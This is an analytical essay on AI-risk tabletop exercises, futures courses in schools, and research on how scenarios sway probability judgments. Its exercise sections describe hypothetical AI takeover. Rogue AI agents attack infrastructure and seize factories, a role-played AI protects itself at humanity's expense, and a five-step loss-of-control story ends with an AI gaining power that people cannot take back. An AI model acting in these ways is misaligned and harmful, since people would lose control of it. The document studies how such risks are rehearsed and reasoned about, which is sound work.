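In a tabletop exercise, the organisers write the story and the participants decide what to do about it. RAND runs a series of these exercises under the name Day After AGI. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a disputed term that roughly means AI able to match people at any intellectual task. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, describe four runs of a scenario named Robot Insurgency. It takes two hours and needs no preparation:

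1. Ten to sixteen people play members of the cabinet-level committee that advises the American president on national security. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor.
2. An expert briefs them on a cyberattack that has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and power and water systems. In Los Angeles, 26 people are dead. Nobody knows who did it.
3. Participants question the expert, discuss their objectives and recommend a response.
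4. The story jumps forward a week, and the expert reports that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. They are spreading through the world's computer systems and have begun to take over factories. Their motives are unknown.
5. Participants make new recommendations and look back at their first ones. In some runs they also work out what people could have done earlier to prevent the crisis.

A notetaker records the discussion, and analysts who watched compare the notes from all the runs.

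The first turn gives participants good practice at considering several possibilities at once, because the best response depends on who or what is behind the attack. If China had launched it, players considered it an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves near Taiwan. If terrorists had done it, players wanted China in a broad coalition. If an AI had escaped human control, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks. They could not mobilise against China and seek its close cooperation at the same time, so they also looked for measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating suspect data centres.

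The notetakers listened for issues, missing capabilities and missing plans. They did not record how likely each player thought each culprit was, so nobody can tell whether the players' suspicions were reasonable or changed sensibly as evidence came in. If the culprit turns out to be a rogue AI, the look back at the end may also make a player feel foolish for having given it a 20% chance in the first turn, even though that could have been the right figure on the evidence available then.

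The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, runs an exercise in which one participant plays the AI. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes a session with about a dozen people, including people playing a US president, a chief of staff and, in one man's case, the whole AI safety community. Each round lasted 30 minutes and covered a few months, and AI improved at the speed forecast in the group's scenario "AI 2027". Adler played the AI and rolled dice to determine its values. The result was an AI that would protect itself at humanity's expense if it had to choose. Adler found it useful to see the situation from the AI's side, which few people get to do by reading a report.

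### Gaps in the plans

After-action reports are most convincing when they describe what participants looked for and could not find. Players in all four runs of Robot Insurgency wanted to shut down dangerous machines, but did not know which were most at risk or whether the government could organise a shutdown. They fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. Two groups discussed what to tell the public and could not agree whether civilians should destroy suspect robots, because some might be needed for the recovery. One group pointed out that the rogue AI would probably have compromised the communication networks that a response depended on.

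*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports similar gaps from exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe developed the exercises with the British government's AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute. Senior officials played cabinet members in a scenario where criminals used FlowGPT, a fictional, government-backed AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, another developer released an equally capable model with few safeguards and open weights, so anyone could download and run it. The government then lost its leverage over the first developer.

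Officials spent time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis because nobody had agreed on a threshold beforehand. National agencies had no baseline assessment of how exposed critical infrastructure was, and the players had to rely on the developer's own account of its model's risks. These findings are useful to a government. For example, it can set a crisis threshold if none exists, or tell officials about one they haven't heard of.

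*Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten RAND exercises on a pandemic that begins with the accidental release of an AI-generated virus, while states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Participants gave top priority to better biological surveillance and early warning. They debated whether AI changes the nature of biological threats or only makes existing ones worse, and whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them.

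A gap that players identify in an exercise is stronger evidence of a real gap if they were likely to know what would fill it. In the third run of Robot Insurgency, nine of the twelve players were junior analysts from RAND or elsewhere, so their being unaware of a government plan would be only weak evidence that none exists. The fourth run is better evidence on this point because it had eleven current or former government employees and no analysts.

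The number of players can make a finding look firmer than it is, because people in the same room influence each other. If group membership accounted for a fifth of the variation in their answers, the 119 participants in the biological exercises would provide about as much information as 37 people questioned separately. Agreement between a few groups can also be due to chance, since a topic that only half of all possible groups would raise has about a one in sixteen chance of coming up in all four.

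### The designer's hand

A storyline alone can also lead participants to their conclusion. Every Robot Insurgency group decided that cooperation with China would be vital against a rogue AI, but the expert had already told them that the AI wasn't acting for anyone and was spreading worldwide. Smith and colleagues say they chose to "lean into" the risk of losing control because the harm could be very large. That is a good reason to prepare for a loss of control, but it doesn't show how likely one is.

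Girven, one of RAND's organisers, says the goal is preparedness, not prediction. Robot Insurgency was set in late 2025 or early 2026, and that period passed without such an attack. By the organisers' standard, neither this nor any other event could count against the exercise, so participants get no feedback on whether the danger they rehearsed was realistic.

Two runs of the AI Futures Project's exercise, described by someone who played in both, suggest that the premise can strongly affect the outcome. In one, the American president was unusually worried about AI and led an international agreement to pause it, and the humans won easily. In the other, China was the worried power, and the AIs won easily. The participant's explanation was that the United States could offer China a share in the future, while China had little to offer an America that was ahead and unconcerned. But the story also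 started only about nine months before superintelligence, and the exercise's leader thought China could have played more boldly. Players can learn more from comparing two premises than from repeating one, though two runs are too few to separate the effect of the premise from that of the players.

The most candid discussion of steering comes from the designers of Intelligence Rising, a game that academics at Cambridge, Oxford and elsewhere have developed since 2018. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 43 games and nearly 200 hours of play. Four teams represent two governments and two technology companies. Each turn, a team chooses up to two policies, which can be anything its members think of, and decides which AI research to fund. Teams may keep these choices secret. The facilitator then resolves all the moves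 at once and describes how the world has changed.

The designers intend the game to explore possible futures and raise awareness of catastrophic risks. They mainly conclude that races to build advanced AI are destabilising, that governments react too slowly and that cooperation is hard. They say they designed the game so that companies race ahead unless governments act early. Governments fell behind in most games, an outcome the rules were partly meant to produce.

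The final dice roll works in a similar way. Each team that builds the most advanced kind of AI rolls separately to see whether it is safe, and one unsafe system is enough to cause a bad ending. If each system had a 70% chance of being safe, two would both be safe 49% of the time, and three would all be safe 34% of the time. It is reasonable to argue that more developers make real races riskier, since each one is another chance for a serious mistake. But the game's rules already assume this, so the 43 games add no evidence for it.

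Some patterns depended less on the rules. The players representing China's government and its technology company usually spent most of the game planning together at the same table, although nobody had told them to. Teams that had signed agreements to slow down often secretly broke them. These patterns reflect what the players, who came from fairly similar circles, expected of China, companies and treaties.

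Gruetzemacher and colleagues list further limits. The three facilitators helped design the game, wrote the paper, and were "both explicitly and implicitly pushing narratives in particular directions". They had filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) still reported that the project "validates growing alarm" about reckless competition. To a reader of that story, the game would look like independent support for a worry about races that its writers already had.

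Designers can reply that a crisis exercise needs a crisis, and that players know the story is made up. That reply works well for officials testing a plan, because they only need to ask whether the plan would hold and can leave others to estimate how likely the crisis is. It works less well for citizens, who usually have no plan to test and may come away mainly with a sense of what will happen.

Working through several scenarios is a partial remedy. On 26 March 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, and the Canadian government's Privy Council Office held a day-long workshop in Ottawa. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, reports that participants considered five futures for 2030. The organisers built these from three uncertainties: how fast AI improves, how well people can control it, and how many developers are in front. In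 one future, AI stalls. In another, advanced AI stops short of matching humans but leaves society vulnerable. In the other three, superintelligence is held by several rivals, held by only one, or out of control.

These futures differ in kind, as Wack's rule requires, but the organisers chose them to bring out neglected security risks and describe the stall as unlikely. The published description of the scenarios comes from a background paper that the organisers sent participants beforehand, and the summary mixes the discussion with earlier literature. Readers cannot tell what participants thought when they arrived or whether the day changed their views.

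### What rehearsal might add to reading

Organisers believe that role-play teaches people things they would not learn from a document. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) presents an early version of Intelligence Rising as a way to train people to reflect on strategic mistakes they can still avoid. The organisers' belief is plausible. An official who reads that governments need a threshold for declaring an AI crisis will probably agree and read on. In an exercise, she has to decide whether the day's attacks cross that threshold while a colleague insists that they don't.

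Tabletop exercises have a long history in other fields. *From Paper to Platform* (2024) describes a search of a large research database that found 418 papers on them as of October 2023, but hardly any contained data on learning. Organisers mostly collected feedback and asked participants how useful the exercise had seemed. One of the better studies surveyed 33 experts in cybersecurity and related fields straight after an exercise and again two weeks later. Those who performed better reported less stress, with correlations between .30 and .37, but the study did not examine whether participants learned anything.

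Exercises about AI have not improved on this. The organisers' write-ups contain no scores for any of the four reasoning skills. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report only what Intelligence Rising's facilitators learned, and say that an evaluation of participants will appear in later work. Girven describes each RAND run as adding data on how people reason under deep uncertainty. These data are notes of what people said, which are useful for studying officials' arguments but include no standard for telling good reasoning from bad.

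The closest thing to a before-and-after result is an organiser's impression of how participants' thinking changed during one session. Fathom, an American non-profit that works on AI governance, held three days of discussions and simulations in 2026. According to Fathom's *The Ashby Workshops* (2026), participants in the session responded to a scenario in which AI could replace effectively every job by 2030. Fathom reports that they arrived thinking about unemployment insurance, basic income and retraining, and left questioning what human participation in the economy is for. It suggests that this shift may be the most important insight from the exercise.

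It may be, and it sounds like people noticing an assumption. But a scenario that removes all jobs pushes people towards this question whether or not their reasoning has improved.

### Who takes part

| Exercise | Participants | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency, four runs | 17 current or former US government people and 33 analysts | 50 |
| RAND's biological scenario, ten runs | Senior officials, analysts and subject experts | 119 |
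| RAND Europe, three runs | Senior officials | 15 to 20 per run |
| Ottawa workshop | Security officials, AI researchers and people from industry | About 30 |
| Intelligence Rising, 43 games | Mostly people with some knowledge of AI | Usually 8 to 12 per game |

In at least 25 of the Intelligence Rising games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to. Five games took place at conferences for effective altruism, a movement in which many people work on AI risk. Thirteen were part of university or other training courses, so the games and courses often reach the same people.

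RAND started its guest list for Robot Insurgency with officials whose offices dealt with AI policy, then added people from other agencies with security responsibilities and people recommended by its invitees and its own AI experts. This method suits an exercise meant to find gaps in government plans, but it is poor for finding out how the exercise affects people, because the guests were likely to take AI seriously before they came. If most of them left worried, their exit answers would not show whether the exercise was the cause. The title of Adler's account says that a simulation changed his thinking, but he already believed that nobody knew how to make AI systems behave as people want.

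Exercises for ordinary citizens are rare. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* mentions hundreds of simulations for policymakers, industry leaders, academics and international partners. CSER's *Intelligence Rising* lists five versions of the game for different audiences, including an educational board game. The AI Futures Project lets people request its exercise through an online form, which mostly reaches those who have already found the website. *Rehearsing the Future* describes tabletop exercises as expensive and exclusive to elite groups, and offers a free digital one for a single player. It simulates an election misinformation crisis, with no human opponents for the player to disagree with.

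The most open event with published results was a four-hour game at the Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences in December 2024. It was open to students, staff and other professionals, and thirty people attended. Palha, Bouwer and colleagues describe the game in *Megagames as a Methodology to Foster Learning in Higher Education*. Players acting as nations, companies, journalists and activists bargained over AI while crises broke out around them. Referees judged how plausible each plan was and then rolled dice. One player felt most engaged when arguing for a plan in front of a referee, because everything the team had discussed then had to "make sense and be convincing". Defending a plan in this way is close to the fourth reasoning skill, tracing what follows from one's assumptions.

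Of the 28 people who filled in a questionnaire afterwards, 11 said they had learned something about AI and ethics, 10 a little, 7 nothing and none "a lot". Asked whether they could now explain and justify ways to reduce the ethical risks of AI, 6 agreed, 9 said they could already do so and 13 disagreed. The option "I already had this knowledge" is a rough substitute for a test beforehand, since it depends on people's memory of what they used to know. The questions concerned privacy, fairness, transparency and similar matters, so a player could do well on all of them without having thought about humans losing control of AI.

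Sixteen of the 28 had doubts about using such a game in their own work, for reasons that included the time and organisation it required and the difficulty of adapting it. According to HvA's *Blog 7. Evaluation MEGA project*, the university's whole project, including talks and a separate climate game, reached around 100 people.

Public courses and talks can reach more people for less effort. 1E9's *AI Safety* (2026) announces a 40-minute festival workshop, held on 2 July 2026, that drew on the wider AI safety community and the work of BlueDot Impact, which teaches AI safety courses. Its organisers promised tools for assessing AI risks, "not pre-made opinions". The announcement also names the two most pressing technical problems as alignment, or getting AI to pursue the goals people intend, and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI reads. Both are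 serious problems, but anyone who read the programme saw the organisers' ranking of the risks before receiving any tools to question it.

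## Studies of futures courses in schools and universities

Schools reach people who would never sign up for a workshop on AI, and a teacher can spend weeks on a subject that a workshop has to cover in an afternoon. Teachers also set and mark tests, which organisers of workshops and crisis games seldom do, but researchers have made little use of this. In five evaluations of futures courses, from Italy, Finland, the Netherlands, Spain and Denmark, only the Dutch team gave students a marked test before and after the lessons, and no team had a comparison class.

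### Where the courses are

Teach the Future, a non-profit founded by people who work in futures studies, supplies teachers with ready-made activities. EdCan's *Hope in the Face of Uncertainty*, an article from a Canadian education network, describes one in which pupils look for trends and the changes they might bring. The teacher can then ask "What if this trend continues?" and "Then what would happen?" The article's example is the growth of AI-generated misinformation online. Pupils might reason that people could no longer rely on the internet, and then propose websites that block AI or local centres that provide reliable information. This gives them practice at tracing consequences, but nothing prompts them to ask whether the trend will last.

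Tamkang University in Taiwan has for decades included futures courses in its undergraduates' general education. The Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies' *Futures Lab byStudents* describes a series of seven workshops in Denmark, which students from twelve institutions attended outside their degree courses. The students worked on food systems, creativity, security and lifestyles. They looked for early signs of change, built scenarios and sorted their assumptions using causal layered analysis, the four-layer method that some Futures Literacy Laboratories use.

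Official documents mention futures skills more often than they explain how to teach them. The OECD, which runs the PISA school tests, made anticipation, action and reflection key parts of its 2018 learning framework. GreenComp, the European Union's framework for sustainability skills, includes futures literacy. Neither document requires schools to teach anything. Finland's 2019 curriculum for upper secondary schools mentions the skills pupils will need in future, but Hyyppä, Rasa and Laherto (2024), in *Fostering students’ systems thinking through futures education*, criticise such curricula for giving no concrete way to bring futures into lessons.

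*Envisioning Futures in School Geography* (Pauw, 2021) reports that even successful futures projects rarely spread beyond individual schools. National exams mostly reward remembering and understanding facts, so teachers who consider futures relevant still leave them out. A country that wanted all its future voters to practise this kind of reasoning would probably have to include it in national exams. Australia may be an exception to the limited spread of futures teaching. *Recognition and operationalization of Future-Scaffolding Skills* (Levrini, Tasquier and colleagues, 2021) notes that the future has been an explicit part of teaching there since the 1960s.

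### Five days in Bologna

The most detailed account of a futures course comes from a European project called I SEE, which builds futures thinking into science lessons. In June 2017 the project held a summer school in Bologna on climate change. Its 31 hours had four parts:

1. Lectures (3 hours). A specialist from the regional environment agency explained why the climate is a complex system. Peter Bishop of Teach the Future introduced the futures cone, a diagram that widens from the present to take in probable, plausible and possible futures.
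2. Laboratory work (8 hours). Students drew their own model of the greenhouse effect, ran experiments and corrected the model. Many people imagine that the gases simply trap heat. The students had to think instead about a balance: when the atmosphere absorbs more of the heat the ground gives off, the ground warms until the planet again sends out as much energy as it takes in.
3. Bridge activities (8 hours). Students read scientific texts and turned them into maps of causes and effects. They marked the feedback loops, in which an effect acts back on its own cause, and found the place of each loop in the whole.
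4. Futures work (12 hours). Students compared scenarios for an imaginary city and questioned a panel of people who work on climate. In groups, they then pictured themselves in 2030 with one climate problem solved, and worked backwards to the present. Futures specialists call this last step back-casting.

The bridge activities teach the difference between predictions and projections. A weather forecaster predicts tomorrow's weather, but a climate scientist cannot predict the climate of 2100 because it depends on what people do. The scientist instead projects how much temperatures will probably rise if emissions follow a given path. A student who understands this difference has a scientific reason to consider several possible futures, and knows that each depends on an assumption.

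Levrini and colleagues studied whether the course taught "future-scaffolding skills", their term for skills that help people build and navigate a picture of the future. They divide these into structural skills, such as recognising causes and breaking a problem into parts, and dynamical skills, such as shifting one's thinking between the local and the global or between the present and the future. The participants were 24 students aged 16 to 19, eight each from schools in Helsinki, Rimini and Reykjavik. Teachers picked them from applicants to get a mixed group, and half had no particular interest in science.

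Before the course, the students wrote an essay about a summer day in 2030, which they revised during the course. They filled in a questionnaire every evening, took part in a group discussion led by their teachers on the last day, and gave an interview the following week. The researchers collected every sentence in which a student described an effect of the course and sorted the sentences under 20 markers, nine for a changed view of the future and eleven for skills. They counted how many students had produced at least one sentence under each marker.

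Students reported new knowledge far more often than new skills. Of the 24 students, 21 said something that showed they knew more about climate change, and 18 mentioned something they could do about it now. The most common skill, shown by 11 students, was thinking about society as well as oneself. Six showed that they recognised causes, and five that they had gone from imagining one inevitable future to imagining several possible ones. One of the five said she had always thought of a single scenario, "often one in which everything falls apart totally". The average student showed fewer than three of the eleven skills.

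Those numbers are hard to interpret because they could be too low or too high. Nobody asked the students to demonstrate each skill, so the other 19 may also have had several futures in mind and not mentioned it. But the interviewers asked which course concepts the students had found most powerful, which invited them to repeat the course's vocabulary. The researchers also rewrote their markers after having trouble applying the old ones to these same sentences, so the final list was bound to fit them.

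Levrini and colleagues recognise that participants may not have the skills they claim, so they checked the claims against videos of the final presentations. They chose two of the five groups because their members' statements had differed so much. One group, which had reported many skills, staged a television talk show set in 2030, in which a geologist, an inventor, a politician and a car manufacturer discussed the switch to electric transport with a man who missed the smell of petrol. The other group, which had reported few, proposed covering all the world's glaciers with aluminium foil and having the countries with glaciers pay for it. This proposal treated melting ice as a problem for those countries alone.

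The talk show displayed many more of the skills, and the researchers take this to support the students' own accounts. But with only two groups, chosen for their contrast, the ranking in the videos would match the ranking in the students' accounts half the time by chance, and the people judging the videos already knew which group had claimed more. Three of the five students with the glacier plan said nothing during the presentation, including one who had described advanced skills earlier, so the video is weak evidence of what each of them could do.

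The presentations are more useful as a test of whether students could map feedback loops, which the eight-hour course had taught. The talk-show group told a mostly linear story in which better batteries led to government money, then to electric cars, then to a healthier planet. The glacier group mentioned that ice reflects sunlight, but its map left out the resulting loop, in which less ice means more absorbed sunlight, more warming and even less ice. Tracing consequences is hard, and the short course did not make these students fluent in it, even on the subject they had just studied.

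### Four drafts of Helsinki

Hyyppä and colleagues studied students' written work, which avoids relying on their opinions of themselves. Eleven students aged 16 to 18 at a science-oriented school took a course of seven lessons over two months. In four small groups, they wrote a hopeful description of Helsinki in 2050 and revised it until they had four versions. Teachers and three visiting experts repeatedly asked difficult questions about consequences. The students also compared their visions with the city's plan to become carbon neutral by 2035, met one of the people who wrote it, and then gave the city a booklet of their work.

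The researchers wanted to know whether the students developed systems thinking, the ability to see how parts of a whole affect each other. For each passage a group added between the first and fourth drafts, they noted whether it concerned society, technology, nature or some combination. They counted passages that joined all three as the fullest evidence.

Some of the additions are impressive. One group reasoned that if people drive less, the city needs less asphalt and could replace some roads with sand. Rainwater would then soak into the ground, plants would do better and small floods would become rarer. Readers can check each step of this reasoning, and the first draft had nothing like it.

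The method could hardly have shown a failure, however, because no group deleted anything and the researchers counted only what was new. A longer text could raise the count but never lower it. The researchers also did not check whether the links were true. One group's final draft says that AI "has not taken jobs from anyone, but created more". The researchers counted this passage as growing complexity because it connects technology with work, but it is also a stock story of technological rescue. Another group wrote that people had overcome their technology craze, although technology still ran nearly everything in the city they described. Hyyppä and colleagues interpreted this contradiction as a sign of developing systems thinking.

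A marker could address this by checking whether the students gave a reason for each link and said what might break it. The sand roads would score well, but the claim about jobs would not. This would come close to measuring the fourth reasoning skill, which is stating assumptions and tracing what follows from them.

### A marked test in Dutch geography

In *Students' Abilities to Envision Scenarios of Urban Futures*, Dutch researchers Pauw, Béneker and colleagues (2018) tried out five hours of lessons on the future of cities in five classes at three schools. Students learned about four trends (sustainability, technology, individualisation and deregulation), designed future cities in pairs, debated them and defended the one they preferred. The researchers marked students on the same test before and after the lessons, about an unbuilt neighbourhood centre in Almere, a fast-growing Dutch city.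 Of the 142 students, 89 were present for both tests and every lesson.

| Part of the test | Maximum | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise trends and apply them | 10 | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| Sketch two scenarios and explain them | 6 | 1.4 | 3.6 |
| Choose a scenario and argue for and against it | 5 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Whole test | 21 | 7.4 | 15.7 |

The gain is very large, about twice the standard deviation of the individual changes. At first, 20 students drew no scenario, 62 drew one and only 7 drew the two the question asked for. Afterwards, 76 drew two. No other school study came as close to measuring whether students can keep several outcomes in mind.

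It is unclear how much of the gain reflects better thinking. Some of it is plainly recall, since the number of students who mentioned deregulation in the first part rose from 2 to 65, as one would expect after a lesson on deregulation. Students had also seen the test before and now knew what a scenario was. The main marker, who was also the first author, knew which papers came from the second round. Pauw and colleagues say that they had no control group because Dutch schools teach no regular futures course to compare with theirs. That is a weak reason, because a class that spent the five hours on ordinary geography could have taken the same test twice to show how much students gain from familiarity alone.

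A second sketch also isn't necessarily a different world in Wack's sense. Most of the scenarios remained fairly one-dimensional even after the lessons. In the weaker classroom drawings, students flew to school with jetpacks past solar panels and houses that had no relation to each other. In a better one, delivery drones had their own highway above the business district, so the students had thought about where a new technology would go and what else needed the space. The best teaching moment in the paper came when a pair had drawn something simple and the teacher asked how the city would get its food, which made the students realize they had assumed the city would have food.

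### Utopian fiction in Madrid

In a *Journal of Futures Studies* paper, Cuevas surveyed American undergraduates in Madrid who read fiction about cleaner energy and fairer societies for courses on writing and on environmental policy. The readings included Ursula Le Guin's *The New Atlantis* and parts of Kim Stanley Robinson's *The Ministry for the Future*. In spring 2023, 43 of the students filled in the futures consciousness questionnaire before and after the readings, about a month apart.

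Scores rose in all five parts, by 2% to 7%. Time perspective improved most, with 26 students up and only 5 down, which is very unlikely to be chance. This is a more positive result than that of the Finnish farmers' study, which found little change. But Cuevas calls the study experimental even though every student read the same books. The students were also taking a course on climate or environmental policy, whose teacher encouraged them to reflect on their energy use, so the novels may have contributed a lot or nothing.

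The study was also meant to cover energy literacy, which means knowing how people use energy and how that affects the climate. Before the course, 46% of the students thought that oil causes the most greenhouse gas emissions worldwide, but coal does. Nobody asked them again after the course, because it aimed at reflection rather than right answers. Cuevas later saw this as a gap and proposes a better design in which one group studies factual forecasts while another practises imagining. Such a trial could show whether imagination helps people think about evidence or only makes them feel more engaged with the subject.

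### What the reviews can support

These weaknesses are typical of the field. *Contributions of futures studies to education* reviews 50 articles published from 2012 to 2022, which remained from 437 search results after the reviewers removed duplicates and articles that had little to do with education. Of the 50, 21 were theoretical, 18 empirical and 11 practical, so nearly two thirds set out ideas or teaching methods without studying them empirically. The reviewers note that the literature covers university teachers and theory more than how school pupils learn, and that it lacks tools for measuring how well people have mastered futures literacy.

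The reviewers' sample contains no article that takes a predictive approach, which helps explain why none of the five evaluations asked students for a probability or tested whether they updated on evidence. Two of the four reasoning skills are missing from this tradition. Negative images of the future were also rare. The reviewers welcome this, but it leaves unclear how a course would treat a danger that may be real.

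*A systematic review of the impact of future-oriented thinking on academic outcomes* (2023) covers 21 studies and concludes that students who think more about the future attend class more, study longer and get better grades. But "future" here mostly means the student's own. A typical questionnaire asks whether a person is inclined to plan ahead, which someone can do without thinking about the future of society. The review is therefore weak evidence that futures courses work.

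Ten of the 21 studies only compared students who scored high and low on such questionnaires. Good grades may cause the higher scores, since a student who is doing well has more reason to look forward to graduating. Family background could also cause both the good grades and the higher scores. The review mentions a finding that students whose fathers had more education were more engaged and more confident.

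The other eleven studies tested exercises. In one well-known kind, called mental contrasting with implementation intentions, pupils picture a goal and the main obstacle to it, then decide what to do when the obstacle appears, such as "If I want to pick up my phone, I will first finish this page." Another kind asks pupils to imagine their future selves and connect them with what they do now. Oyserman and colleagues tested a classroom program of this kind in 2006 and found that it raised test scores and initiative and reduced absences compared with a control group. These are respectable results about studying, but they don't show that a futures course raises grades, and they aren't evidence about whether one improves reasoning about a public question.

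However, the review gives reason for caution about courses built on hopeful visions. In Oyserman's work, picturing success changed pupils' behaviour only when they connected it with realistic strategies. Another of the review's sources, by Kappes, Oettingen and Mayer, found that positive fantasies predicted low achievement among disadvantaged students. Back-casting may protect against this because it makes students spell out the steps, but the glacier group also used back-casting and arrived at the foil.

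### Frightening futures and hopeful ones

Teachers have good reason to prefer hope. In surveys and essay studies cited by Levrini and colleagues, many young people expect their own lives to go well and the world to go badly, without connecting the two. Some futures scholars argue that focusing on threats narrows people's thinking, while hope helps them notice alternatives. Hyyppä and colleagues add that accurate but grim forecasts can leave people feeling helpless. EdCan presents futures literacy as an answer to widespread anxiety among young Canadians. Pauw encountered this helplessness as a geography teacher, when pupils answered questions about the future with "How should I know?" or said that they had no influence on it anyway.

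Students tend to report more hope after a course. In a Copenhagen program of seven workshops, which just over 40 students had chosen to take, fewer than half felt hopeful at the start and a clear majority did at the end. Nearly half finished the program strongly believing that their choices today can shape the future, and the share who felt comfortable questioning dominant assumptions more than doubled. The organisers did not publish exact figures. They say almost all the students could already imagine several futures when they arrived, so the course had little left to teach them about that.

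The evidence on agency is weaker. Among the students in Madrid, 19 scored higher on agency after the course, 13 lower and 11 the same. If scores that changed were equally likely to rise or fall, a split at least that uneven would occur more than a third of the time. In the Helsinki drafts, the writers rarely specified who brought about the better city. Two groups described change mostly in the passive voice, and the researchers remark that the forces behind it remained unexplored.

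None of the five teams measured anxiety with an established scale, so nobody can tell from this work whether a futures course calms worried pupils or a badly taught one frightens them. The Bologna results suggest that teaching people what experts are doing about a problem is a plausible way to give them hope without playing down the danger. Eleven of the 24 students mentioned learning what experts do about climate change. One said, "Now I know there are people working to improve this situation."

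Agency will be harder to teach with advanced AI than with climate. The Bologna students mostly talked about things they could do themselves, such as wasting less food. Such actions have no obvious equivalent for the risk that people lose control of a powerful AI system, which a teenager would influence by voting, campaigning or choosing a career. Only six of the 24 spoke about new roles for citizens or politicians, which is the kind of agency that democratic deliberation needs. A pupil who leaves a course on AI believing that her daily choices will settle the matter is more confident but understands the risk less accurately than before.

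### Does any course cover advanced AI?

AI comes up in futures courses mostly because pupils mention it. Pauw's thesis opens with classroom remarks, the first of which is "Robots might outsmart us", and a common stereotype among pupils is a future in which technology fixes everything. Pupils therefore know both of these familiar stories about AI before any organiser introduces them. In the Helsinki drafts, AI writes most of the software, spreads information about the city and consumes scarce natural resources. None of the published excerpts mentions the possibility that AI might act against people's wishes.

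The I SEE partners later wrote modules on AI, carbon sequestration and quantum computing. The skills that Levrini and colleagues counted come from the climate course, so they don't show how well the AI module works. Some of the method should transfer. Students could map Davidson's loop between better AI and faster AI research, then look for what might slow it. Projections would also suit the subject, because students can question a condition such as "if companies keep doubling their computing power".

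Climate teachers can teach agreed science in the laboratory hours, and the disagreement that follows is over what to do. With advanced AI, experts disagree about the science too. A teacher who presents one group's model as settled would misrepresent the science, and so would one who dismisses the danger. Back-casting from success also needs a companion exercise for this subject. Students could start from a bad outcome in 2035, work backwards to the decisions that would have allowed it, and then compare the two chains of decisions.

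Official work on AI in schools concentrates on present tools. The European Commission and the OECD published a draft AI literacy framework for primary and secondary schools in May 2025 and planned a final version for 2026. The draft has four areas: engaging with AI, creating with it, managing it and designing it. Pupils learn to decide when to use AI, whether to accept, revise or reject what it produces, and how it can amplify bias or consume energy. They also learn to connect its social effects with its technical capabilities and limits. This is useful groundwork, since people who don't know why a chatbot makes mistakes will struggle to judge forecasts about its successors. But none of the draft's competences covers reasoning about how much more capable AI might become or how sure anyone can be.

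PISA, which tests fifteen-year-olds around the world, plans to add an assessment of media and AI literacy in 2029. It is intended to test, in a simulated online environment, whether pupils can judge the credibility of what they find and use digital and AI tools sensibly. Like the framework, it is about questioning current tools and content.

A test that already asks pupils whether to trust an online article could add questions about the future without much difficulty. It could give them an article in which a company announces that its AI will replace most office workers within two years, then ask what the company is assuming, how likely they think the outcome is, and what they would expect to see after one year if the announcement were wrong.

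## Experiments on how scenarios change judgment

A pupil who reads that a company's AI will replace most office workers within two years will probably find the claim more believable if the article also explains how it will happen. The explanation may contain good evidence, but it also adds events that must all occur, and each one lowers the chance that the whole account is right. Psychologists have studied this effect since the 1970s, and researchers later tested whether working through several possible futures corrects it or makes it worse.

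### Why a detailed story seems likely

In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging two things together more likely than one of them alone. They ran one experiment at a 1982 forecasting congress with 115 participants, mostly professional analysts. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the chance that this would happen and the Soviet Union would also invade Poland. The typical estimate was 0.14% for the break in relations and 0.47% for the break and the invasion together, although the break happens whenever both events do.

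Each analyst saw only one version, so none contradicted herself. The invasion gave the second group a reason for a break that the first group may not have thought of. The detailed story may therefore have pushed the second group's estimate too high, or the bare question may have left the first group's too low. People can overestimate or underestimate AI risks in the same two ways.

Imagining an event can also make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 American presidential election, John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. He reported in 1978 that people rated a candidate's chances higher if they had imagined him winning. The usual explanation is that people judge how likely something is partly by how easily it comes to mind.

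Steven Sherman and colleagues found in 1985 that imagining an event can make it seem either more or less likely, depending on how easy it is to picture. People who imagined catching a disease with familiar symptoms, such as headaches, thought they were more likely to catch it. When the symptoms were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver, trying to imagine the disease made it seem less likely. People who imagine AI risks may therefore overestimate the chance of a robot uprising, which is easy to picture, and underestimate the chance of a slow handover of decisions to software that nobody fully checks, which is hard to picture.

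Scenarios can also change experts' judgments. Crawford's (2021) doctoral thesis, *A Scientific Exploration of Scenario Planning, Thinking, and Cognitive Biases*, reviews the field's experiments and describes several that Tetlock published in his 2005 book. After experts worked through scenarios in which a country's situation improved or deteriorated, they rated both extremes more likely than they had before. Specialists shifted more than professionals without special knowledge of the subject. In another exercise, experts considered ways that past events might have gone differently, and the probabilities they gave to the separate alternatives added up to more than the probability they gave to the whole set.

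The same thing can happen in a workshop on AI. Someone who puts the chance of a disaster at 25% may then discuss four kinds of disaster and give each of them 15%. If no two of the four can happen together, she has now implied a total of at least 60%, which contradicts her first figure. That figure may have left out dangers she had not thought of, or the discussion may have inflated her later figures. She can't tell which from the numbers alone.

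### Five steps and the other routes

A typical story about losing control of AI has several steps:

1. AI does most AI research by 2030.
2. Progress then speeds up sharply.
3. One of the resulting systems pursues goals that its developers did not intend.
4. The developers fail to notice in time.
5. The system gains power that people cannot take back.

Suppose a reader gives each of a scenario's five steps a 70% chance, assuming that the earlier ones have happened. The whole scenario then has a chance of about 17% (0.7⁵). Many people would guess a much higher figure, because every step seems more likely than not. For the whole scenario to have a 70% chance, each step would need about 93%.

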